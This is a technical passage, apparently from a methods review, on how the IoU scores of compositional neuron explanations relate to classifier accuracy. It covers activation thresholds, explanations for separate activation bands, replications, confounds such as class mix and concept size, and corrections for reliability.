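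A high threshold, such as the top 0.5% of positions, gives a sharper contrast, but the resulting lift describes only strong activations. Suppose the classifier is right on 68% of the 500 images that most strongly activate a neuron, on 58% of the next 1,500 and on 53.6% of the remaining 8,000, or about 55% overall. A threshold that admits the top 5% of images gives a lift of 13 points, while one that admits the top 20% gives an accuracy of 60.5% when the neuron is active and a lift of 5.5 points. A lift is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the threshold.

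Moving the threshold can also change the explanation. La Rosa and colleagues searched for formulas describing 100 neurons at thresholds from the top 0.5% to the top 50% of activations. As the threshold fell, colours became more common in the formulas and objects less common. They argue that the larger active areas cannot fully explain this, because colours and objects cover areas of similar size in the dataset. They conclude that neurons respond to different concepts at different levels of activation. A researcher who lowers the threshold to get more active images therefore has to find and score the explanations again, or the IoU and the accuracy will describe different behaviour.

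### Explaining weak and strong activations separately

In their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into bands instead of choosing one threshold. They used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort all the activations above zero into five groups of similar values. The lowest and highest values in each group set the limits of a band. For each band, they then searched for the formula of up to three concepts that best matched the positions whose activations fell within it.

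Five searches per neuron would have been slow, so they sped up the beam search by estimating the highest IoU each candidate formula could reach and skipping those whose estimate was too low for them to be chosen. In a test on 100 neurons, this cut the number of formulas scored per neuron from about 39,700 to 129, and the time from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

The mean IoU was 0.27 in the weakest band and fell steadily to 0.09 in the strongest. The formulas for the weakest band were mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", that fit almost every image, and many neurons shared the same few formulas. The higher IoU in this band therefore does not mean that weak activations are easier to understand. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks and got formulas of this kind for every band. They therefore treat such formulas as what the search returns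 when there is no pattern to find, and call the bands that have them unspecialized.

In a sample of 128 neurons from the ResNet-18, 93% of the weakest bands were unspecialized, as were 37% of the second-weakest, 1% of the middle bands and none of the two strongest. In a DenseNet-161 layer where activations can be negative, the values near zero fall in the middle band, and 95% of the middle bands were unspecialized. So whether a band is unspecialized depends on how close its activations are to zero, and IoUs from different bands are not comparable. Pooling the bands in one correlation with accuracy would treat activations that match no particular concept as the most interpretable ones.

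A neuron's concept often becomes more specific as its activation rises. Unit 455 responds to streets at every level, but in increasingly particular settings at higher ones. Other neurons respond to unrelated things at different levels. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over their full range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a neuron as polysemantic unless the formulas for all five bands were related, and they caution that the judgements are subjective. Still, a neuron that appears to detect a single concept at its strongest activations may well respond to something else at weaker ones.

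This matters because activations far below Network Dissection's threshold also influence the classifier's predictions. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one band at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking the weakest band changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other bands changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, nearly as many as masking the whole strongest band.

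These results do not show whether the classifier is more accurate on images in the bands with better explanations. La Rosa and colleagues list the correlation between IoU and accuracy within a band as a possible statistic, but their tables do not include it.

### How much of a neuron's effect the strongest activations carry

The experiment in which Oikarinen and Weng set single neurons of a ResNet-50 to zero gives a more direct measure of how much strong activations matter. They used ImageNet's validation images and looked at two changes for each image: whether the classifier went from right to wrong or the reverse, and how its loss changed. (The loss is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the right class a lower probability.) They expressed each change as a fraction of the classifier's total over all images. The neuron's impact on image $x$ is then

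$$I(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{accuracy}(x) - \Delta\text{loss}(x)}{2} ,$$

where both differences compare the intact network with the one that lacks the neuron. The impact is positive if the neuron helps. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the neuron's average activation, added up the sizes of the impacts without regard to sign, and computed how much of the total came from the images at the top of the ranking.

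| Images that most strongly activate the neuron | Share of effect, early layers | Share of effect, late layers | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 3.5% | 14% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 15% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 59% | 85% | 77% |

("Early" and "late" stand for the first and last of the network's four main groups of layers.)

Each strongly activating image matters more than an average one. In the late layers, the top 2% of images account for about seven times their proportional share of a neuron's effect. But they are so few that most of the effect comes from the other images. If 5% of images count as active, as in the estimate above, they account for between 14% and 39% of a late neuron's effect. Accuracy when active at that threshold is therefore a reasonable measure of how well the classifier does when the neuron responds strongly,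 but a poor measure of how well it does across all the images where the neuron influences the answer.

These shares cannot replace accuracy when active, because they don't measure whether a neuron's effect is good or bad. A neuron that worsened the classifier's predictions on all its top images could have the same shares as one that always improved them. Oikarinen and Weng also studied a network trained to recognise objects, so the exact percentages may not hold for a scene classifier.

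It is probably best to report accuracy when active at the threshold that defines the explanation, and also at one or two lower thresholds or in separate bands. If accuracy is higher only for the top 0.5% of activations, the neuron is informative when it responds strongly, but most of its influence remains unexamined. Narrow bands contain fewer images, so each figure should have its own margin of error.

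### Choosing the layer

Accuracy when active is easy to compute for a neuron in any layer, since it requires only the neuron's activations and the classifier's final answers, but it is easiest to interpret near the output. Mu and Andreas studied only the last hidden layer of each network, where a single weight connects each neuron to each class, and left earlier layers as an open question. In their language model, they did not study the part that reads the sentences word by word, because its features are often far removed from the representation that the model uses for its answer.

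A correlation that holds in the last hidden layer may well be absent in early layers, for two reasons. First, early neurons tend to respond to simple features such as edges and colours, which appear in photographs of every class, so the images that activate them are likely to be close to a random sample and the lift close to zero. Second, strong activations account for less of an early neuron's effect, so a high threshold discards more of it. In Oikarinen and Weng's early layers, the top 10% of images account for 15% of a neuron's effect, not much more than if all images mattered equally. Researchers should therefore measure each layer separately rather than pool the neurons.

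### Keeping the images separate

The test images should not include any used to train the classifier. A network can label many of its training images correctly because it has partly memorised them, which raises the measured accuracy for all neurons and hides mistakes the network would make on new images.

The images used to measure accuracy should also differ from those used to find and score the explanations. A formula may fit the scoring images by luck, and if the same images determine both the IoU and the accuracy, the two can rise together because of the choice of photographs. Suppose a small collection contains unusually clear bedroom photographs, with large beds in full view. The bed neuron's active positions will overlap well with the beds, which raises its IoU, and the classifier will recognise the rooms more easily, which raises its accuracy. A different collection might not show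 the same pattern.

Oikarinen and Weng fitted their explanations on 70% of the images, kept 10% for validation and scored the explanations on the remaining 20%. This is a good model for fitting and scoring explanations. A researcher who also wants to measure accuracy when a neuron is active can fix the explanation and the threshold on one set of images, then count the classifier's correct answers on another. The threshold has to stay at the same activation value so that "active" means the same thing in both sets of images, even if slightly more or less than 0.5% of positions in the new images exceed it.

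The images used to measure accuracy need only class labels, not the pixel labels needed to find and score explanations. That set can therefore be much larger, which is the easiest way to shrink the margins of error. But the two sets may come from different collections, and a neuron that matches beds well in one may match them less well in the other.

One way to avoid this is to have a program label the pixels, so that both sets can come from the classifier's own data. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Mu and Andreas suggested using a segmentation network, which marks the objects in an image. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) presents such a method. It performs about as well as earlier methods on images that people have annotated, and it also works on collections without such annotations. However, explanations based on a program's labels can differ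 from those based on human labels, partly because the two kinds of label may describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Checking a sample of the program's labels by hand is therefore worthwhile before using the resulting IoUs.

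## Correlating explanation quality with accuracy across neurons

The last step is to check whether neurons with higher IoU also have higher accuracy when active. Mu and Andreas did this for all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, using formulas of up to ten concepts. The correlation was 0.31, so the classifier was right somewhat more often when a better-explained neuron was active. In their language model the correlation was −0.60, so that model tended to make more mistakes when a better-explained neuron was active.

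### How strong a correlation of 0.31 is

The Pearson correlation $r$ measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear trend. Here, $r$ is the average over all neurons of IoU times accuracy, with each measured in standard deviations above or below its mean. A neuron that is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in IoU and 1 above in accuracy contributes 1.5 to the average, while one that is 1 above in IoU and 1 below in accuracy contributes −1.

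A straight-line fit on IoU accounts for about 10% of the variance in accuracy across neurons (the square of the correlation). The rest comes from other factors, including chance.

It may be easier to imagine picking two neurons at random and betting that the better-explained one has the higher accuracy. If IoU and accuracy together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the probability of winning is

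$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} .$$

| Correlation | Variance accounted for | Chance that the better-explained neuron has the higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81% | 86% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 70% |
| **0.31** | **10%** | **60%** |
| 0.12 | 1% | 54% |
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| **−0.60** | **36%** | **30%** |

In the scene classifier, then, the bet would win about six times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss.

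A correlation of this size is more useful for comparing large groups of neurons than for judging one. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy when active has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across neurons. The best-explained quarter of neurons would then average about 6 points more accurate than the worst-explained quarter. But knowing a single neuron's IoU would reduce the typical error in guessing its accuracy only from 8 points to 7.6.

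If the 512 neurons were independent observations, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.23 to 0.39. Mu and Andreas give a p-value below 10⁻¹³, which also assumes independence. But the neurons are not independent. According to the paper's appendix, they share only about 196 one-word labels, with 15 neurons labelled "pool table" and 11 labelled "corridor". Neurons that respond to the same thing are active on many of the same photographs, so their accuracies will be similar. Counting the 196 labels as the independent observations would widen the interval to roughly 0.18 to 0.43. This adjustment is crude, but it suggests that the correlation in this network is very unlikely to be zero.

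All 512 neurons come from one training run of one architecture, so neither interval accounts for variation between networks. Another run on the same photographs might give a noticeably different correlation.

Sampling error in the measured accuracies, by contrast, weakens the correlation. If a quarter of the variance in measured accuracy were noise, the correlation between IoU and the true accuracies would be $0.31/\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.36.

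### Why longer formulas strengthen the correlation

The correlation in the scene classifier rose as Mu and Andreas allowed longer formulas. They attribute this to longer formulas explaining the neurons' behaviour better. Four neurons from their paper show how formula length changes the ranking.

| Neuron | What it responds to | IoU, one concept | IoU, up to three | IoU, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
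| Unit 106 | Sports grounds | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Unit 6 | Domes | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Unit 24 | Beds, fireplaces and other things | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Unit 16 | Gyms, windmills and other things | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |

Units 106, 6 and 24 have nearly equal explanation scores with one-word labels, which is misleading because unit 106 detects one kind of place, while no short description fits unit 24. Formulas of ten concepts are enough to separate them. If neurons like unit 106 are associated with higher accuracy than neurons like unit 24, a ranking based on long formulas will correlate with accuracy more strongly than one based on single words.

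Unit 16 complicates this account because its IoU more than triples even though Mu and Andreas judged it polysemantic. A formula can list ice rinks, windmills, fire escapes and subway corridors together, which raises the unit's IoU above the dome neuron's. We therefore cannot tell from the correlation of 0.31 whether the classifier is more accurate when monosemantic neurons are active. That would require comparing accuracy for the neurons that people judged meaningful with accuracy for those they judged polysemantic, and the paper does not report this comparison.

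### The opposite result in a language model

The language model classifies how a hypothesis sentence relates to a premise sentence. If the hypothesis follows from the premise, the correct label is "entailment". The model was trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas studied the 1,024 neurons in the model's last hidden layer, using 10,000 validation pairs from the same corpus.

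The concepts on their list were much simpler than the task. Most recorded whether one of 2,000 common words, or a given part of speech, appeared in the premise or in the hypothesis. Four others recorded how many words the two sentences shared. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the formulas could use an operator that was true if any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word appeared.

With formulas of up to three concepts, the correlation between IoU and accuracy when active was −0.60. This is stronger than the correlation in the scene classifier, but it comes from far fewer neurons. Judging from the appendix's figures on repeated explanations, about 76 neurons met the minimum of 500 active pairs. The 95% interval is therefore wider, from about −0.73 to −0.43.

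Mu and Andreas attribute the reversal to the kind of rule their concepts can express. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires reasoning about what both mean, so if a few words are enough to predict when a neuron is active, the neuron is probably following a shortcut.

Unit 39, for example, is active mainly when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and its last-layer weights raise the score for contradiction and lower the other two. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" changes the model's prediction to contradiction, although the premise is only that three women are preparing a meal. Unit 15 also pushes the prediction towards contradiction when the hypothesis mentions eating, sitting or sleeping, and unit 99 pushes it towards entailment when the two sentences share most of their words.

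Formula length has the opposite effect here, with shorter formulas giving a stronger negative correlation. A neuron that follows a one-word rule already has a high IoU with a short formula. Longer formulas also begin to fit neurons that do something more complicated, so a high IoU no longer distinguishes the neurons that follow shortcuts. With invented numbers, a "nobody" neuron might score 0.45 with one concept and 0.47 with ten, while a more complicated neuron rises from 0.10 to 0.40, shrinking the gap between them from 0.35 to 0.07.

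The model clearly uses shortcuts, but it is less clear that they cause the negative correlation. The validation pairs come from the same corpus as the training pairs, so "nobody" is a good clue to contradiction in both. A model that relies on it should usually be right on the validation pairs that contain it.

Many of the best-explained neurons may also not be following shortcuts. For 31 of the roughly 76 neurons, the best single-concept explanation was that the premise, or the hypothesis, contains a singular noun. Most pairs meet this condition, and meeting it is hardly evidence for any answer. Unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, higher than unit 39's 0.465, because its formula requires little more than a noun in the premise and the absence of a few words from the hypothesis. Mu and Andreas describe this neuron as not well explained.

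Such high scores are possible because the language model's threshold of zero allows a neuron to be active on most pairs. If a neuron is active on 60% of pairs and its label is true of every pair, its IoU is 0.60 even though the label doesn't distinguish any pair from another. Neurons active on most pairs also have little lift. If neurons that are active less often have higher accuracies, a negative correlation follows even without shortcuts. Repeating the analysis without the noun neurons, or comparing only neurons that are active equally often, would show how much activation frequency affects the correlation.

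### Whether the list of concepts determines the sign

Mu and Andreas conclude from the two results that the relationship between interpretability and accuracy depends on which concepts one searches for. The scene classifier's concepts are ones people consider relevant to recognising scenes, so a neuron that matches them is probably detecting useful evidence. A neuron that matches the language model's concepts is probably detecting something superficial, because those concepts are too shallow for the model's task.

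This is plausible, and the scene classifier's list is even closer to its task than a list of objects would be. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) reused the list and kept 1,093 concepts, of which 518 are objects, 96 are parts of objects, 11 are colours and 468 are kinds of scene. Some of these scenes, such as "corridor", are also classes in the classifier's task. La Rosa and colleagues found that most one-word labels from Network Dissection are scene names. A neuron with a high IoU for "corridor" is close to being a detector for one of the classifier's possible answers, whereas no concept on the language model's list is that close to the answer "contradiction".

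However, this comparison does not establish that the list is responsible, because the two experiments also use different networks, tasks, thresholds and rules for which neurons to include. Changing the maximum formula length changes which explanations are available within one network, but Mu and Andreas describe this as strengthening or weakening each correlation, not reversing it. A more direct test would keep the scene classifier and change only the list, for example by removing all 468 scene names. If the correlation fell to zero, the original result would mostly reflect neurons that detect the scene the network is supposed to identify.

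### The reviewer's objection

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Mu and Andreas's paper thought that the results showed little connection between explaining individual neurons and the model's accuracy, even where the correlation was positive. The reviewer asked the authors whether this was because individual neurons contribute little to accuracy or because the method fails to find explanations that relate to the model's decisions.

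The authors agreed that poor explanations could hide a relationship. They wrote that interpretability is defined by the concepts one chooses, so finding no correlation might only mean that one chose the wrong concepts. They added that both of their correlations were noisy but highly significant.

The objection about size applies even to statistically significant correlations. With 512 independent neurons, any correlation above about 0.09 would be significant at the usual 5% level, although it would account for less than 1% of the variance. The reply also doesn't address whether individual neurons contribute to accuracy. The paper presents the correlations under a section title about whether interpretable neurons contribute to accuracy, but accuracy when a neuron is active does not measure that neuron's contribution.

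The part of the reply about concepts makes the general claim very hard to refute. A positive correlation would mean the concepts suit the task, a negative one that they capture shortcuts, and a zero correlation that they are the wrong concepts. If we choose among these descriptions only after seeing the correlation, no result could count against the claim.

The narrower claim about this scene classifier is easy to test, since anyone can repeat the measurement with the same network and concepts. The general claim would also become testable if researchers sorted the concepts before measuring accuracy. They could separate things that help to define a scene, such as beds and stoves, from things that only accompany it, such as watermarks or a particular tint. The theory predicts a positive correlation for the defining features and a negative one for the accompanying features, at least on photographs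 where the latter no longer appear with their usual scene.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Makinwa and colleagues came closest to a replication. They used the same kind of scene classifier and the 22,210 annotated images of ADE20K. For each neuron, they measured accuracy on two sets of images rather than on exactly the images that activate it. The larger set has every image that activates the neuron or matches its explanation, and the smaller set has only the images that do both. For a bed neuron, the larger set includes bedroom images that don't activate the neuron, while the smaller set excludes images that activate the neuron but have no bed.

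They also compared IoU with their own score, detection accuracy, which is how often the neuron's active area overlaps the explanation in images that contain it. Despite its name, this score does not measure whether the classifier is right. The table gives each score's correlation with the classifier's accuracy.

| How they chose the formula | IoU, larger set | IoU, smaller set | Detection accuracy, larger set | Detection accuracy, smaller set |
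|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest IoU, up to three concepts | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Highest detection accuracy among the candidates | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Lengthened only while detection accuracy improves | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.27 is close to the original 0.31, and the correlation for IoU again rose with formula length. This gives some support to the original result, but the correlations were much lower on the smaller set, the images where the neuron is active and its description is true. With a correlation of 0.12, the better-explained of two neurons has the higher accuracy about 54% of the time. With single concepts the correlation was only 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero for 512 neurons. So on these images, IoU is a very weak predictor of whether the classifier will be right.

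Detection accuracy had a higher correlation, reaching 0.58 for single concepts on the smaller set. If this score is a fair measure of interpretability, the link between interpretability and accuracy is considerably stronger than Mu and Andreas found. But the score doesn't count activations on inputs outside the label, so a label that is too narrow can still score well.

Makinwa and colleagues treat the higher correlations as evidence that detection accuracy is the better score. They assume that well-explained neurons should go with accurate predictions, which is the question here. If researchers choose a measure of interpretability because it correlates with accuracy, they cannot then use that correlation as evidence that interpretable neurons are more reliable.

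Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, studied networks that classify graphs rather than images, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. They report that accuracy when active does not work well as a measure in these networks because many neurons are redundant. For instance, in a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, at least three neurons detect nearly the same group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms.

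Xuanyuan and colleagues replaced accuracy when active with the absolute correlation between a neuron's activation and the network's loss. A neuron that is more active when loss is low can therefore score the same as one that is more active when loss is high. They trained ten networks on each of two datasets, one of molecules and one of online discussion threads. The score rose with interpretability for the molecules and rose slightly for the threads. This suggests that the activations of interpretable neurons carry more information about whether the network will do well. It does not show that the network does better when those neurons are active, because a neuron that is reliably active when the network makes mistakes would also score highly.

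Other papers have extended the explanation method without repeating the accuracy test. La Rosa and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16, and to networks trained on ImageNet, but compared only the quality of the explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin worked on finding the best formula, while *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* focuses on replacing human annotations. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found formulas for neurons in programs that play blackjack and land a simulated spacecraft. They checked some of the formulas by altering the situation and watching the program's choice change. This tests individual explanations, but not whether better-explained neurons are associated with better play. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*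 (2024) measured accuracy after removing neurons, but did not correlate accuracy with explanation quality.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the vision result on a second image classifier using the original measure of accuracy, or of the negative result in another language model. The effort of finding explanations does not account for this gap, because Makinwa and colleagues had already found them for 256 neurons in AlexNet, 2,048 in a ResNet-50 and 2,208 in a DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365. They reported correlations with accuracy only for the ResNet-18.

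## Ruling out other causes of the correlation

Some third property of a neuron, such as how easy its images are, could raise both IoU and accuracy when active, so the two could be correlated even if interpretability has no effect on accuracy. Mu and Andreas report no check for this, and nobody else appears to have published one for their correlation, so the checks below for class mix, scene names, confidence, concept size and shared images are proposals. There is published work, however, on how much explanations change with the probing images.

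A third property has to be fairly strong to produce a correlation of 0.31 alone. If it correlates at $a$ with IoU and at $b$ with accuracy, and nothing else connects the two, then IoU and accuracy correlate at $a \times b$. Reaching 0.31 takes, for example, 0.56 for both. Weaker links can still account for much of the result. The correlation that remains after allowing for the property is

$$r_{\text{remaining}} = \frac{r - ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}} .$$

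With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.4$, a correlation of 0.31 shrinks to 0.14.

### Easy classes

A kind of scene that contains one distinctive object may be easy both to classify and to describe. The neuron for that object would then have a high IoU, and the classifier would have high accuracy when the neuron is active simply because those images are easy to classify.

To check this, one works out the accuracy to expect from the classes alone. If $m_{n,c}$ of the $m_n$ images that activate neuron $n$ belong to class $c$, and the classifier's accuracy on that class is $a_c$, the expected accuracy is

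$$E_n = \sum_c \frac{m_{n,c}}{m_n}\, a_c .$$

The neuron from the earlier example is active on 500 images. The classifier is right on 68% of them, compared with 55% overall. If 300 of the 500 come from a class with 80% accuracy and 200 from a class with 45%, the expected accuracy from the class mix alone is (300 × 0.80 + 200 × 0.45)/500, or 66%. The neuron's lift then falls from 13 points to 2, and with a margin of error of about 4 points it may be zero.

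Repeating this for every neuron gives adjusted lifts to correlate with IoU. If easy classes produced the original correlation, the adjusted correlation will be near zero and IoU will correlate with $E_n$.

The adjustment can remove too much of the lift when a neuron is active on most of a class. Suppose a neuron is active on 90 of 100 corridor photographs, and the classifier gets 72 of those 90 right (80%) and 6 of the other 10 (60%). Accuracy on corridors is 78%, so the adjusted lift is only 2 points, although accuracy is 20 points higher when the neuron is active. Comparing active and inactive images within each class avoids this problem, but ten inactive images are far too few to measure accuracy reliably, so the test set would have to be much larger.

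Whether easy classes are an objection depends on what the correlation is used for. Someone who only wants to know how far to trust the classifier when this neuron is active can use the 68% as it stands, but only the 2 points support the claim that describable neurons go with better classification of the same scenes.

### Scene names among the concepts

Some of the 468 scene names on the concept list are also classes the classifier predicts. For a neuron that detects one of these scenes, IoU and accuracy measure almost the same thing.

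Suppose a test set has 600 corridor photographs, and the classifier answers "corridor" whenever a particular neuron is active. If the neuron is active on 500 images and 400 of them show corridors, its IoU, counted by image, is 400/700, or 0.57, and its accuracy when active is 80%. If only 250 of the 500 show corridors, the IoU is 250/850, or 0.29, and the accuracy is 50%. The better-explained neuron necessarily has the higher accuracy here, because both measures are calculated from the number of active images that show corridors.

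Real classifiers do not follow single neurons this closely, but scene labels are common. Mu and Andreas list the first 40 neurons of the layer without selecting them. By a rough count, the best one-word label for 25 of them is a kind of place, such as "auditorium", "operating room" or "badlands". These 25 have a mean IoU of 0.056, compared with 0.052 for the other 15, so scene names do not seem to explain which neurons score well with one-word labels. They may matter more in longer formulas. The highest ten-concept score among the 40 is 0.23, for a neuron whose formula is mainly auditoriums, theatres, conference centres and lecture rooms. The correlation with accuracy also grows with formula length, and class detectors may be part of the reason.

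Removing the scene names from the list, as suggested earlier, would test this. Good scores do not seem to require scene names. La Rosa and colleagues also explained neurons using Pascal, a dataset labelled only with colours, objects and parts of objects. Formulas of three concepts averaged an IoU of 0.09 there, compared with 0.08 on ADE20k, where formulas could include scenes. This is only a rough comparison because the images differ, and they did not relate these scores to accuracy.

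A correlation that survives the deletion could still come from class detectors. A neuron that detects bathrooms may match "toilet" best once "bathroom" is off the list. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) give some reason to suspect this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They trained simple models to recognise each Broden concept from a network's features, and compared the results with how well a scene classifier recognises its classes. On a score that adjusts for how rare each concept or scene is, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, toilets 39.9%, showers 18.8% and bathtubs 11.1%. A network that recognises bathrooms better than bathtubs may not be relying on bathtubs to do so.

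The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, since some of them had barely more than ten example images. But it suggests a further check, which is to score every neuron as a detector of each of the 365 classes and use its best class score as the third property in the formula for the remaining correlation.

### The classifier's own confidence

A strongly active neuron in the last hidden layer often raises one class's score well above the others, so the classifier gives its answer a high probability. Classifiers tend to be right more often when this probability is high. If well-explained neurons happen to be active when the classifier is confident, the classifier's accuracy when they are active will also be high.

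A strong activation does not always raise confidence, so one has to measure the link. In the invented example with the bed, lamp and stove neurons, doubling the bed neuron's averaged activation lowers the probability of "hotel room" from 59% to 55%, because the neuron has a slightly larger weight for "bedroom" than for "hotel room".

A simple version of the check resembles the adjustment for class mix. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of the images to which it assigns a probability above 0.8, and on 40% of the rest. If 300 of a neuron's 500 active images are above 0.8, the expected accuracy based on confidence alone is (300 × 0.85 + 200 × 0.40)/500, or 67%. If the observed accuracy is 68%, the remaining lift is 1 point.

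Logistic regression does the same without dividing the images into groups. If $p$ is the probability of the chosen class and $z_n$ is 1 when neuron $n$ is active and 0 otherwise, one fits

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta_2 z_n .$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much the neuron's activity adds to $p$ in predicting correctness. Correlating $\beta_2$ with IoU across neurons shows whether the activity of well-explained neurons adds more.

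A neuron can have a value near zero and still help the classifier. It may help by making right answers more probable, and controlling for the probability $p$ then hides its contribution. The check therefore shows only whether watching the neuron is useful to someone who can already see the classifier's confidence. Testing whether the classifier needs the neuron requires experiments that remove it.

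### Concept size and frequency

Every neuron in the scene classifier is active at 0.5% of positions, so a concept's size limits the IoU a neuron can have with it. The highest possible IoU is the smaller of the neuron's and the concept's shares of positions divided by the larger. The table also gives the IoU a neuron would have if it were active at random.

| Share of positions the concept covers | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU |
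|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 0.01 |

A scene name covers the whole image, so a kind of scene found in one image in 200 covers 0.5% of positions. If each image has one of the 468 scene names, the average kind covers about 0.2% and cannot have an IoU above 0.43. Below 0.5%, more common scenes can reach a higher IoU. If the classifier is also more accurate on more common scenes, IoU and accuracy will rise together even if all neurons match their concepts equally well. Above 0.5%, the maximum IoU falls as concepts become more common, so very common concepts have no such advantage.

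Joining concepts with OR also brings the area of a small explanation closer to 0.5%, which helps explain why longer formulas score higher. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) mentions fixing the length in advance and penalising long formulas as usual remedies for this inflation. Mu and Andreas set the same maximum length for every neuron, but the resulting formulas can still cover very different areas.

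Replacing IoU with precision would make the problem worse, because precision does not penalise broad explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* points out that the search then settles on combinations of colours.

One can check for an effect of size by recording the share of positions and the share of images that each formula covers, and including both in a regression of accuracy on IoU. Another option is to divide each IoU by its highest possible value, since a score of 0.05 is poor for a concept that could reach 1 but is half the maximum for one that can only reach 0.10.

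### Neurons that share images

Counting distinct one-word labels roughly corrected for neurons that are active on the same photographs, but this doesn't work for the ten-concept formulas used to find the 0.31 correlation. According to Mu and Andreas, only 42% of one-word labels belong to a single neuron, compared with 97% of three-concept formulas and all ten-concept ones. Two neurons that are active on the same photographs of pool halls can therefore have different formulas and be counted separately.

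Resampling by image deals with this directly:

1. Draw images at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the old one. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute every neuron's accuracy when active on the new set, and then the correlation with IoU.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or so, and see how widely the correlations vary.

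Resampling the photographs preserves the dependence between neurons, because a difficult photograph that appears twice in a new set counts twice against every neuron it activates. Resampling the probing images as well captures the uncertainty in IoU. Each draw adds some noise, so the resampled correlations will average slightly below the original. Their spread therefore matters more than their average.

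Resampling adds little computation, since the network has to process each image only once. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) used the same technique to test neuron labels in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. For CLIP-Dissect, which labels neurons with the help of a model trained on images and text, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time.

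Like the earlier intervals, this one leaves out variation between networks, which one can measure only by training several.

### Noise in both measurements

Random error in IoU weakens the correlation, just as sampling error in accuracy does. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance across neurons that is not random error. If the errors in the two measurements are independent, then

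$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{IoU}} \times R_{\text{accuracy}}} .$$

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.75 (√0.56) times the true one, so an observed 0.31 would imply a true correlation of 0.41. Correcting for this would also widen the rough interval, which allows for neurons with the same label, from 0.18–0.43 to 0.24–0.57.

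Those reliabilities are only illustrations, but both are easy to estimate. For accuracy, the estimate requires only the standard error and the spread across neurons. Suppose accuracy when a neuron is active has a standard deviation of 8 points across neurons. A neuron with 500 active images has a standard error of about 2.1 points, which gives a reliability of 1 − 2.1²/8², or 0.93. With 100 active images, the reliability falls to 0.66.

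One can estimate the reliability of IoU by splitting the probing images into random halves, scoring each formula on both and correlating the two sets of scores. If this correlation is $h$, the reliability on the full set is $2h/(1+h)$, so a correlation of 0.54 between halves means a reliability of 0.70.

The correction is wrong if the errors in IoU and accuracy are correlated, which can happen when both are measured on the same photographs. The observed correlation may then already be too high. The formula also inflates any part of the correlation that comes from easy classes or scene names, so it should be applied after checking for those.

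### How stable explanations are

Yan and colleagues measured how often Network Dissection gives a neuron the same label when the probing images change slightly. They drew 100 resamples of the images and relabelled every neuron on each one.

| Network | How often a neuron's commonest label recurred | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.3 |
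| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 |

(The last two are newer designs. Both figures are averages over neurons.)

None of these networks is the scene classifier, and how often a label recurs does not measure how reliable its IoU is. A neuron whose label alternates between "river" and "water" may have nearly the same IoU each time. Still, the range from 28% to 91% is a reason to measure stability in each network instead of assuming it.

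Yan and colleagues also derived limits on the error in the score itself. For IoU, the error depends on the number of images $N$ in which the neuron is active or the concept is present. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

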